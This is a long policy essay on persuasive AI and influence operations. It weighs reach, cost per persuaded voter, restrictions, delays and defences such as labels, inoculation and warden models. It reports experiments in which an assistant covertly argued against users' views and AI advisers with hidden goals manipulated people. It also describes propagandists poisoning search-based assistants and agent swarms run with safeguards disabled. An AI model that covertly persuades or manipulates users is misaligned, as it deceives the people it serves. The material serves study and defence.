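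Much of the defence doesn't require a persuasive model. Recorded Future used generative AI to sort through CopyCop's articles and identify their themes, and Goldstein is working on ways to tell AI personas from people. Testing how persuasive a model is, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, requires experiments on volunteers but not an influence campaign. A government that wants to change minds, for instance about vaccines, can offer a chatbot under its own name and leave people free to ignore it. Training that chatbot purely to persuade would be unwise, because accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose in the British experiments, and the government would probably tell its citizens more falsehoods.

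## What persuasion at scale needs besides the model

A persuasive model does not change public opinion by itself. Its operator also needs a way to reach an audience, such as accounts, a website, a broadcaster or a list of phone numbers. People in that audience must listen or read for long enough to take in the argument, and trust the source enough to accept some of it. Any change in their opinions must then last and affect something, such as a vote. In an experiment, the researchers supply the audience and pay for its attention.

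Some propagandists already have a way to reach an audience. Anthropic closed four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media, including a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. An employee of one outlet had Claude write captions and voice-over scripts for live broadcasts, and some of this material aired. Claude saved these users a lot of editing work, but the audience came from the broadcasters. Some pieces still reached few people; one Telegram post that matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views.

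Researchers have begun to study the last step, from opinion to action, in papers such as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), but most of the experiments measure only opinions.

### The arithmetic of reach

Suppose an operator invites a large number of people to talk with a chatbot that shifts opinion by 9 points, about as much as the small Llama model did with its reward model. If 1% of them hold a full conversation and 40% of the effect lasts a month, the average shift across everyone approached is

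0.01 × 9 × 0.40 = 0.036 points

on the 0–100 scale. Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but they have very different room to grow.

| Change to the example | Share who talk | Effect in points | Share that lasts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9 | 40% | 0.036 |
| The chatbot matches the most persuasive conversations in the British experiments | 1% | 15.9 | 40% | 0.064 |
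| The effect never fades | 1% | 9 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Ten times as many people talk | 10% | 9 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Everyone talks | 100% | 9 | 40% | 3.6 |

A better model could increase the result, but by less than a factor of two, and perfect persistence would multiply it by 2.5. The share of people who talk to the model matters most because it could in principle rise a hundredfold. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about online content in general. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

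### What a persuaded voter costs

The 1% in this example is close to what researchers found when they tried to recruit listeners. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and estimates the cost of both. In its survey experiments with 10,417 people, conversations with Claude models were about as persuasive as videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after a month.

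The researchers then tried three ways of getting people to talk to the chatbot. They advertised it on Meta's platforms, advertised it again with an offer of $1 per conversation, and priced the same conversation on the survey website Prolific. A "persuaded voter" here is one additional supporter of the policy, which is easier to win than a changed vote in an election.

| Method | Cost of one conversation or showing | Cost per persuaded voter |
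|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Campaign video on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Two messages is also well below the average of seven exchanges in the British experiments.

Chatbots appear cheaper than videos in the table because Chen and colleagues assumed that a video would keep only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, while a chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about the video. The median estimate was 14%, which would bring the cost of a voter persuaded by video down to about $7. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, a voter persuaded through Prolific would cost about $340. Chen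 and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people recruited through Meta engaged with it less than those on Prolific.

Better models would reduce the cost somewhat. In an August 2025 experiment with newer models, Chen and colleagues found that conversations raised support for the same policy by 20 points instead of 13. If the same share of the effect lasted, the $48 cost would fall to about $31. But a better model would not make more people answer the advertisement.

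It would also be hard to spend much money this way. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000, or about one for every 2,300 people who saw it, at a cost of roughly $4 million if prices stayed the same. Those 57,000 supporters could matter if they all lived in one closely divided state, but an advertiser cannot choose who will accept.

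### Assistants that already have an audience

A company that runs a popular assistant or companion app does not need to advertise for listeners. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots. If a company could get 60% of its users to hear a political argument, and each conversation worked as well as in the example, the average shift after a month would be 2.16 points, 60 times the result for a chatbot that has to find its own listeners.

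*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters from three American states. They first spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose assistant that the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The other participants had an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

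The single open conversation changed the share of people supporting a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed it by 1 point, within the margin of error. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero and about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason was that the assistant had few chances to make the argument. The researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up naturally when people discuss work and money, but after five weeks only a third of the users in the covert group had encountered the argument. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics for conversation. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument, and the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of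 the group's conversations.

The covert argument was also weak even when people received it. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect on people who received the covert argument was only about a fifth of the open conversation's, and those who received it more often were no more persuaded.

However, "little effect" means little compared with a laboratory conversation. Averaged over all users, including those it never reached, the covert assistant shifted opinion by about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. In the worked example, the average shift across everyone approached is 0.09 points before the effect fades. So a company that already has the audience might shift opinion more than ten times as much per person with weak, occasional remarks as an outsider would with a strong argument that few people hear.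 The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the participants were paid to have ten conversations a week and the researchers had picked an issue on which few people have firm views.

People rarely give an assistant such openings in ordinary use. The same paper cites Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude and users asked for advice on how to vote in 0.01%. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations ended in a recommendation, and that politics took up about 20% more of the conversations in states that held primaries in May. A company would therefore have more openings close to an election, when persuasion has the least time to fade.

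A company could create more openings for persuasion by raising politics uninvited, but users would notice. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and news outlets soon reported it. Even the restrained assistant in the experiment was slightly more likely to be called biased by its users, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it, though they used it as much as everyone else while the experiment lasted.

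Companion apps might be more persuasive than this assistant, because their users talk to them at length and may be fond of them, though the experiment did not test one. The assistant's effect was somewhat larger among people who already trusted it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Borrowing an assistant's audience

An outsider can sometimes reach an assistant's users without controlling the assistant. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims.

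Assistants that search the web are most vulnerable to disinformation on subjects that reputable news organisations have not covered. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from a group that tracks disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. Both repeated false or contested claims from pro-Kremlin websites in about 70% of 128 answers. The test looked for subjects where assistants are vulnerable, so the figure does not describe answers to ordinary questions.

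A propagandist who plants a story this way needs websites, but not a persuasive model. The assistant supplies the audience and some of the trust. Its provider can still interfere, for instance by excluding known propaganda sites from searches, as GDI suggests.

### How far known operations have spread

The few ratings on the Breakout Scale suggest that the model is not the main obstacle. If it were, operations with the best models should spread furthest, but the rated ones do not follow that pattern.

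| Operation | Model | Category | Who assessed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian election platform | Claude | Two | Anthropic |
| Iranian state propaganda | Claude | Three | Anthropic |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Claude | Three | Anthropic |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | ChatGPT | Four | OpenAI |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | ChatGPT | Five | OpenAI |
| CopyCop (Russia) | Small self-hosted Llama 3 | About Three to Four | Inferred from Recorded Future's description |

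Recorded Future reports that CopyCop's stories regularly attract a lot of attention from real users on several platforms and have reached mainstream politics before, which matches Categories Three and Four. CopyCop therefore seems to have spread further with a small model than the Malaysian platform did with a leading one and about 1,000 fake accounts. Pro-Russian influencers with real followers share CopyCop's stories, which probably explains much of the difference. Dark Clark has the highest rating in the table, and its operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports to their superiors.

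Six operations are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the assessors don't seem to apply the scale consistently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. Nimmo's original definition would put it in Category Two. Timing also matters, because Anthropic may have banned the Turkish company that ran the Malaysian platform before its messages could spread, while CopyCop has had years.

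CopyCop may be trying to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses a Clemson University study that followed the network's invented stories about Ukraine's president through social media and into Google searches. It describes Russian operations as mostly trying to change what people talk about. An operator with that aim needs a good story and people to spread it, and would gain little from a chatbot that can move opinions by 9 points.

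### Could AI agents supply the reach?

Experts disagree about how much AI will help with distribution. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, accepts that AI can increase the amount and quality of foreign propaganda but treats its influence on public opinion as an open question. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon thinks AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results in the near future and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

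Schroeder, Cha and colleagues are more alarmed in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025). They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks on their own) that keep the same identities over time, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. One person could run thousands of these identities across several platforms.

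During the Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this partly reflects the limits of human labour. They argue that AI agents could map a social network, find the communities most open to a message and join them, so nobody would have to click on an advertisement. The agents could write in each community's own style, which would make them harder to detect than accounts that copy and paste. They could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that work.

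A swarm might not need to win arguments either, because people often take their opinions from those around them. Thousands of apparently independent voices could make a fringe view look normal. The chatbot experiments can't rule this out because they measured the effect of a single conversation.

Parts of the prediction have come true. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel used agents built on downloadable Chinese models for every stage of their campaigns. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false posts. In most cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards. The report, which relies on unnamed American officials and security researchers, also suggests that Iran no longer depends on hosted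 models, as it did in its earlier known operations.

But the campaigns were crude, and opening an account is much easier than getting people to read its posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), published a month later, concludes that the components of swarms are emerging but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. Schroeder and colleagues are right about what holds propagandists back, but it is less clear that agents can overcome it. If a platform shows most of an operation's posts to the same 1% of users, writing ten times as many may only give those users more to read. A stranger's reply on social media is also more like the covert assistant's brief remarks than a nine-minute conversation.

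### Restrictions on distribution

Controls on accounts, advertising, payments and distribution still apply after a model has spread, because they don't depend on which model the operator uses. They also limit how many people the operator reaches, which can vary more than the effect on each person. Forcing an operator to replace the March 2025 version of GPT-4o with the small Llama model and its reward model would cut the persuasive effect by a quarter, from about 12 points to 9. If a social media company removed half of the operator's accounts, the average shift in opinion across the population would fall by half, provided the other accounts did not pick up the lost audience.

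Removing accounts is the most common of these controls. It clearly hinders operators, as the campaign against Sanae Takaichi and GoLaxy's trouble on Facebook show, but it has to continue indefinitely. The Malaysian platform regularly changed its accounts' internet addresses to avoid detection, and agents that open accounts by themselves make lost accounts easier to replace. Jackson and Hendrix report that X recently took down a network of 200,000 accounts, which shows that mass removal is possible and that a single network can be that large.

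Advertising and payments are easier to control because money leaves records. An operator who copied the $1 offer on a national scale would have to buy about $1.5 million in advertisements from Meta and then pay more than a million strangers. Meta could refuse the advertisements or ask who was behind them. Phone companies can also block people who break the rules when sending text messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns are experimenting with AI that texts voters, sometimes to persuade them.

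Schroeder and colleagues also want to target the businesses that sell fake followers and ready-made influence campaigns. Among other measures, they propose that platforms pay nothing for content spread by swarms, give fake engagement less weight when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on automated traffic. Platforms may resist because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, so the researchers suggest that advertising markets or app stores could drop platforms that do not comply.

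Requiring proof that each user is human would be stricter, but millions of people have no identity documents, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents may also need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues prefer systems that let a verified person post without revealing their name. They also want detection to look for secret coordination between accounts rather than judge whether posts are true, partly because a government could abuse any of these powers.

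If an assistant's own provider uses it for covert persuasion, no outside platform can remove the provider, because the provider controls the channel. But the persuasion has to appear in the assistant's answers, so an auditor could check for it by sending the same questions every week and looking for a sudden change in slant.

We have very little evidence on how well any of this works. Schroeder and colleagues do not measure the effect of their proposals, and they expect operators to adapt, so they aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover. Platforms publish counts of the accounts they remove, but these do not show how many people would otherwise have seen the posts or changed their minds. To find out, a platform could first remove a random half of a fake network and compare how far the two halves' messages spread, though it would have to leave known propaganda online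 in the meantime.

American companies also have no control over some channels. They cannot remove posts from Eitaa, the Iranian messaging service, or take a Russian state broadcaster off the air in Russia. They can remove CopyCop's fake accounts from their own platforms, but many of the influencers who spread its stories are real people posting under their own names.

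## What a delay is worth

A restriction that only delays persuasive AI can still prevent some harm while the delay lasts, and people may use the time to become harder to manipulate. Several researchers think this chance to prepare is the main reason to want a delay.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, made this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to people who want to track advanced chips, guard model weights and build in safeguards to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists indefinitely. She agrees that the danger is real but thinks indefinite prevention is the wrong goal.

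Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning whichever models are currently the best, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. A frontier policy only ever has to cover the few companies that can afford to train the best models, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so a policy that targets it has to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

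Persuasion is a fixed capability in the sense that a chatbot able to move opinion by 9 points can do so whether or not a better one exists.

Toner suggests treating the diffusion lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Much of the preparation she has in mind, such as stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic, involves no AI. Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's wide availability, and better forecasting can lengthen it by letting people start preparing sooner. She therefore accepts some restriction, provided people understand that it is temporary.

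The buffer is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put two leading open-weight models 93 and 177 days behind the best closed ones on 3 December. For persuasion at the level of the August 2024 GPT-4o, the buffer has already run out. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly increase the danger from models that have already spread, which is roughly what the reward model did with the small Llama model.

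### Five steps from a model to a harmed election

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a framework for working out what preparation would involve. They divide the path from a new capability to its eventual damage into five steps and look for a way to interrupt each. Election manipulation is one of their examples.

| Step | In an election | What could interrupt it |
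|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing political material | The company makes the model refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Propagandists get access to it | Staged release, or access only through the company's servers |
| Use | They produce fake recordings or run covert accounts | Avoidance: criminal penalties, proof that each new account belongs to a human |
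| Initial harm | Voters believe false things about the election | Defence: public awareness campaigns, records of where a picture came from, detection tools |
| Impact | The result departs from what voters want, or people stop trusting elections | Remedy: open investigations and, in extreme cases, a new election |

Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two steps "capability-modifying". Avoidance, defence and remedy are forms of adaptation, which means trying to reduce the damage from a technology on the assumption that it will spread. The researchers compare the two approaches to climate policy, where countries both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

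Remedy is the weakest part of the framework when the harm is persuasion. Bernardi and colleagues cite elections that countries have rerun, including ones in Germany and Malawi. But Berlin voted again because polling stations had run out of ballot papers, and Malawi because officials had altered tally sheets, which are faults a court can examine. Romania's case was closer to persuasion. In December 2024, its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign for the leading candidate. Nobody could tell the court how many votes the campaign had changed. If the persuasion took place in private conversations, there might not even be an identifiable campaign.

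The framework also includes a cycle for society to repeat, in which people identify and assess a risk, identify and assess possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep doing this. Some adaptation happens by itself, but it can be slow. Governments took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. Researchers have assessed the risk of persuasive AI in some detail but have only begun to test responses.

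### Resilience instead of extraordinary powers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more suspicious of restriction than Toner is. Their *AI as Normal Technology* had already recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In May 2026 they defended that approach in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

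They consider a government measure more extraordinary the more of these three features it has: it responds to harm that is only expected, it restricts people other than those who would cause the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The American order against Anthropic, which came a month later, had all three.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such measures are expensive and have to keep growing. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though uranium is a bottleneck. To keep an AI capability from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps control where researchers can move, all to gain a few months. A single advance that made training much cheaper could then undo the effort, and a society that had relied on it would be unprepared.

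Narayanan and Kapoor take their historical examples mostly from computing. The American government once used export controls to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up, and encryption now protects online banking. Programs that search for software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who had better access to their own code. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the early years of the internet were rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

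They also argue that governments neglect resilience because it needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict one company. This explains well why governments choose restrictions, but it also weakens the case for relying on resilience. Even if preparation is the better policy, it won't make citizens safer if their government is too disorganised to carry it out.

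### Why preparation may need restriction

Critics of the resilience approach doubt there will be enough time. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers did. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, Anthropic reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed only 75 by 22 May. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines, take much longer than software repairs.

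Attackers can also move faster than defenders. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Helen Toner contrasted a teenager in a basement, who can use a new model immediately, with thousands of infrastructure companies that have to go through very old code. She expects a "dangerous transition period" even if AI eventually favours defence. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, after which past rates of adaptation would be a poor guide.

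If defenders need more time than the lag allows, a restriction may be the only way to get that time. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares access limits to a quarantine, which is useful if someone is making a vaccine in the meantime. China's strict Covid policy kept the virus out for about two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few elderly people took them. When the policy ended, a wave of deaths followed.

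Some mistakes are permanent, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights. A candidate who wins an election through manipulation may appoint judges or sign treaties before anyone finds out. The timing of a delay can therefore matter more than its length, and a six-week delay that covers an election may do more good than a six-month delay at another time.

The two camps agree more than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary testing before a release could give defenders more time, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to build defences early so that they don't panic and impose bans later. They still disagree about how much force a government should use to gain a few more months.

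### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how delay and preparation interact. Suppose misuse of a new capability does 100 units of harm a year while society is unprepared, and we count the harm over the ten years after the capability is first demonstrated. Without a restriction, misuse starts on the day of the demonstration. A restriction delays it by two years.

If nobody prepares, the total is 10 × 100 = 1,000 units without the delay and 8 × 100 = 800 with it.

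Now suppose that preparation starts at the demonstration and halves society's vulnerability every two years. After t years, misuse does harm at a rate of 100 × 2^(−t/2) units a year. The total harm between year a and year b is the integral of that rate:

H = 100 × (2 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(−a/2) − 2^(−b/2))

The part before the last bracket is about 288.5. Without the delay, misuse runs from year 0 to year 10 and totals 288.5 × (1 − 0.031), or about 280. With the delay, it runs from year 2 to year 10 and totals 288.5 × (0.5 − 0.031), or about 135.

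Finally, suppose people learn only from exposure, so vulnerability starts to fall only when misuse begins. The delay then leaves eight years of harm, starting from full vulnerability, with a total of 288.5 × (1 − 0.063), or about 270. The table rounds all results to the nearest 5.

| | No delay | Two-year delay | Harm the delay avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody prepares | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Preparation starts at the demonstration | 280 | 135 | 145 |
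| People learn only from exposure | 280 | 270 | 10 |

Preparation alone avoids 720 units of harm, and the delay alone avoids 200. In a society that prepares, the delay avoids fewer than 200 units because less harm remains, but it still halves what remains because it covers the two years in which people are most vulnerable. If people learn only from exposure, the delay adds no preparation and mostly moves the same harm to later years. It avoids 10 units in that case only because the count stops after ten years.

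A delay can also backfire. Suppose the restriction makes a government feel safe, so it waits two years to start preparing when it would otherwise have started at once. The total is then about 270, so the restriction has achieved almost nothing. If the late start also slows preparation, so that vulnerability halves every three years, the total rises to about 365, which is worse than with no restriction.

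These results generously assume that the restriction stops all misuse for two years, that misuse then begins at full strength, that operators never find ways around the defences, and that the defences cost nothing. The first assumption is the least realistic for persuasive AI, because blocked users can switch models. If half of the misuse continued during the delay, the harm avoided in the first two rows would fall by half.

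### Can anyone patch an audience?

Software's vulnerability could plausibly halve every two years, because a company can write one repair and send it to millions of machines. People have no equivalent flaw to repair. A voter who never changed her mind on hearing new evidence would be safe from persuasive AI, but she would be unable to learn. At best, preparation can make people more careful with one-sided or deceptive arguments while leaving them open to sound ones.

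The simplest measure is to label AI as AI, but this does not seem to protect people from being persuaded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in the last week of July, just before the EU's disclosure rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had argued for them effectively in the earlier British experiments. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent one. The label added little information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found much the same with written messages about policies.

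Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do worked better. A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. A law could require political parties to make such disclosures, but a covert operator would ignore the law or lie.

A general warning doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The participants, 3,208 Americans in two experiments, then talked with a model that usually argued against their own view on housing or another political topic. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48%, though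 that figure may be too optimistic. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the change by about 2 points, from an average of 8.4 without a warning, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter.

Participants in both studies saw the warning immediately before the conversation. It is unclear whether a warning would still work a month later or after people had seen it a hundred times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that repetition might weaken theirs.

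Some evidence suggests that a warning leaves people open to good arguments. In *Just the facts*, telling believers in a conspiracy theory that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its debunking. The researchers had planned groups large enough that they would probably detect a halving of the effect. Debunking worked much less well when the AI could not use facts and evidence. People may therefore discount a persuader's opinions but still accept its evidence. This would be reassuring only if they could tell real evidence from invented evidence, and the contest with debaters suggests that they mostly can't.

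### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Another approach is to train people in advance. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the most common method, psychological inoculation. Inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then refutes a weak version of the false claim. Some inoculations address a particular claim, while others teach people to recognize a technique used in many false claims, such as scapegoating.

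*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested short videos about three such techniques. The 50-second videos made people better at telling manipulative posts from honest ones and improved their decisions about what to share. The 20-second versions helped viewers recognise the techniques but mostly failed to improve their judgement of the posts.

Recognising a technique in a test is easier than noticing it unprompted. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) examined whether the skill carries over to a feed and found that inoculation had limited effect there. The wider evidence is also less solid than it looks. In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025)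 raised serious doubts about a widely cited review of inoculation studies. The American Psychological Association's statement also relied on that review.

Inoculation may work especially poorly against persuasive chatbots. The videos teach people to notice scapegoating and quotations taken out of context, but the chatbots in the British experiments were most persuasive when they gave many apparent facts in a reasonable tone.

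*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial that teaches people about the AI itself. The user plays a language model in training, choosing the next word and then the reply that would earn the highest reward. In a study of 274 Americans, those who took the tutorial had 42% lower odds of giving in when an AI asked for money or recommended a particular hotel than those who watched a video on the history of AI. The result was only just statistically significant. The tutorial group was also less likely to give to Save the Children, the one clearly good cause in the study, though that difference could be due to chance.

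### Using AI to answer AI

Defenders can also use persuasive models. Costello and colleagues gave people whom an AI had talked into a conspiracy theory a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew whom the AI had misled and what it had told them, and a health agency answering a real propagandist would know neither. People who need the correction may also not look for it. After the misleading conversations, participants trusted AI more than before.

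AI can also respond to claims in public or on request. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), personalised AI replies moved people's beliefs towards the truth by 0.35 on the study's scale, compared with 0.1 in the control group. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that AI fact-checkers helped people judge recent headlines, whereas a 2024 study had found no significant benefit. The newer fact-checkers could search the web and answer follow-up questions, which may explain the difference. But both fact-checking studies found that people also believed the AI when its verdict was wrong. According to *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, fact-checks in general often miss the people most vulnerable to misinformation, and a false claim can keep influencing people after they have accepted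 the correction.

A more ambitious idea is to have a second AI watch the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions with an AI adviser, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. Some advisers had a hidden goal, and they achieved it 65.4% of the time. When a "warden" model read the conversation and privately warned the user of manipulation, the rate fell to 30.4%. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser, so defenders may not need the best AI. However, the user has to install the warden and let it read everything, and the experiment did not test political opinions.

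Bernardi and colleagues also mention proof that an account belongs to a human and records of where a photograph or video came from, but they report no measurements of how well either works. Records of origin help people check a picture but don't show whether an argument is sound.

### The cost of general distrust

Each of these defences can also make people reject honest advice. The warden cut manipulation by 35 percentage points, but it also reduced the success of honest advisers by 8.6 points, partly because it misclassified a fair discussion of two job candidates as an attempt to steer the user. The second effect matters because most advice is honest. If 10 in every 1,000 conversations are manipulative, a warden with the rates in this study would prevent 3 or 4 bad decisions and discourage about 85 good ones. If both matter equally, it does more good than harm only when more than about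 one conversation in five is manipulative. The real harm is probably smaller, because some of the decisions counted as lost were sensible compromises, such as sending an AI one file instead of giving it access to a whole folder. Still, a warden makes more sense for messages from strangers than for every conversation.

Evidence is mixed on whether warnings and tutorials reduce trust in AI in general. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust after their warning. Fan and colleagues found that trust fell after their tutorial, but about as much as it did after the history video. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign behind it and supported harsher penalties. An honest vaccination campaign that disclosed its aims might face the same reaction.

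Distrust can also spread to real evidence. A politician can then dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend." A public awareness campaign that exaggerates what AI can do would increase that advantage.

### What the delay costs

The worked example leaves out the good uses that a restriction also blocks. A delay that avoids 145 units of harm over two years is worth having only if the uses it blocks are worth less than about 72 units a year. For a society that learns only from exposure, the limit is about 5 units a year.

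Delaying persuasive AI may prevent only modest harm, because covert persuasion achieved so little in the field experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* concludes that a company would have to persuade people openly to achieve much, which is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. The benefits of persuasive AI may also be modest, because few people would seek out a chatbot that tells them they are wrong. But a health agency has less reason to hide what it is doing, so it can use the open conversations that work best.

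Delay also concentrates control. Ee and Kraprayoon admit that limits on access divide people into haves and have-nots and make it hard for outsiders to check what developers say about their models. They want defenders to get access before attackers do. CEPA's *Cybersecurity* warns that unless this happens, restrictions may at best delay attackers and may leave defenders worse off. It is usually clear who the defenders are in software, because somebody maintains the code, but in politics every party believes it is correcting its opponents' falsehoods, so whoever gave out early access would have to take sides.

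The most serious drawback of restriction is surveillance. A government that wanted to keep a small persuasive model out of circulation would have to search private computers for it. The effects measured so far come nowhere near justifying such searches.

A pause of a few months before a company releases an unusually persuasive model is much less burdensome, because it affects one company and requires no searches. But others will know what to prepare for only if the company measures how persuasive the model is and publishes the result. Publishing those measurements would be useful even without a pause, because people could start preparing earlier and no use of the model would be blocked.
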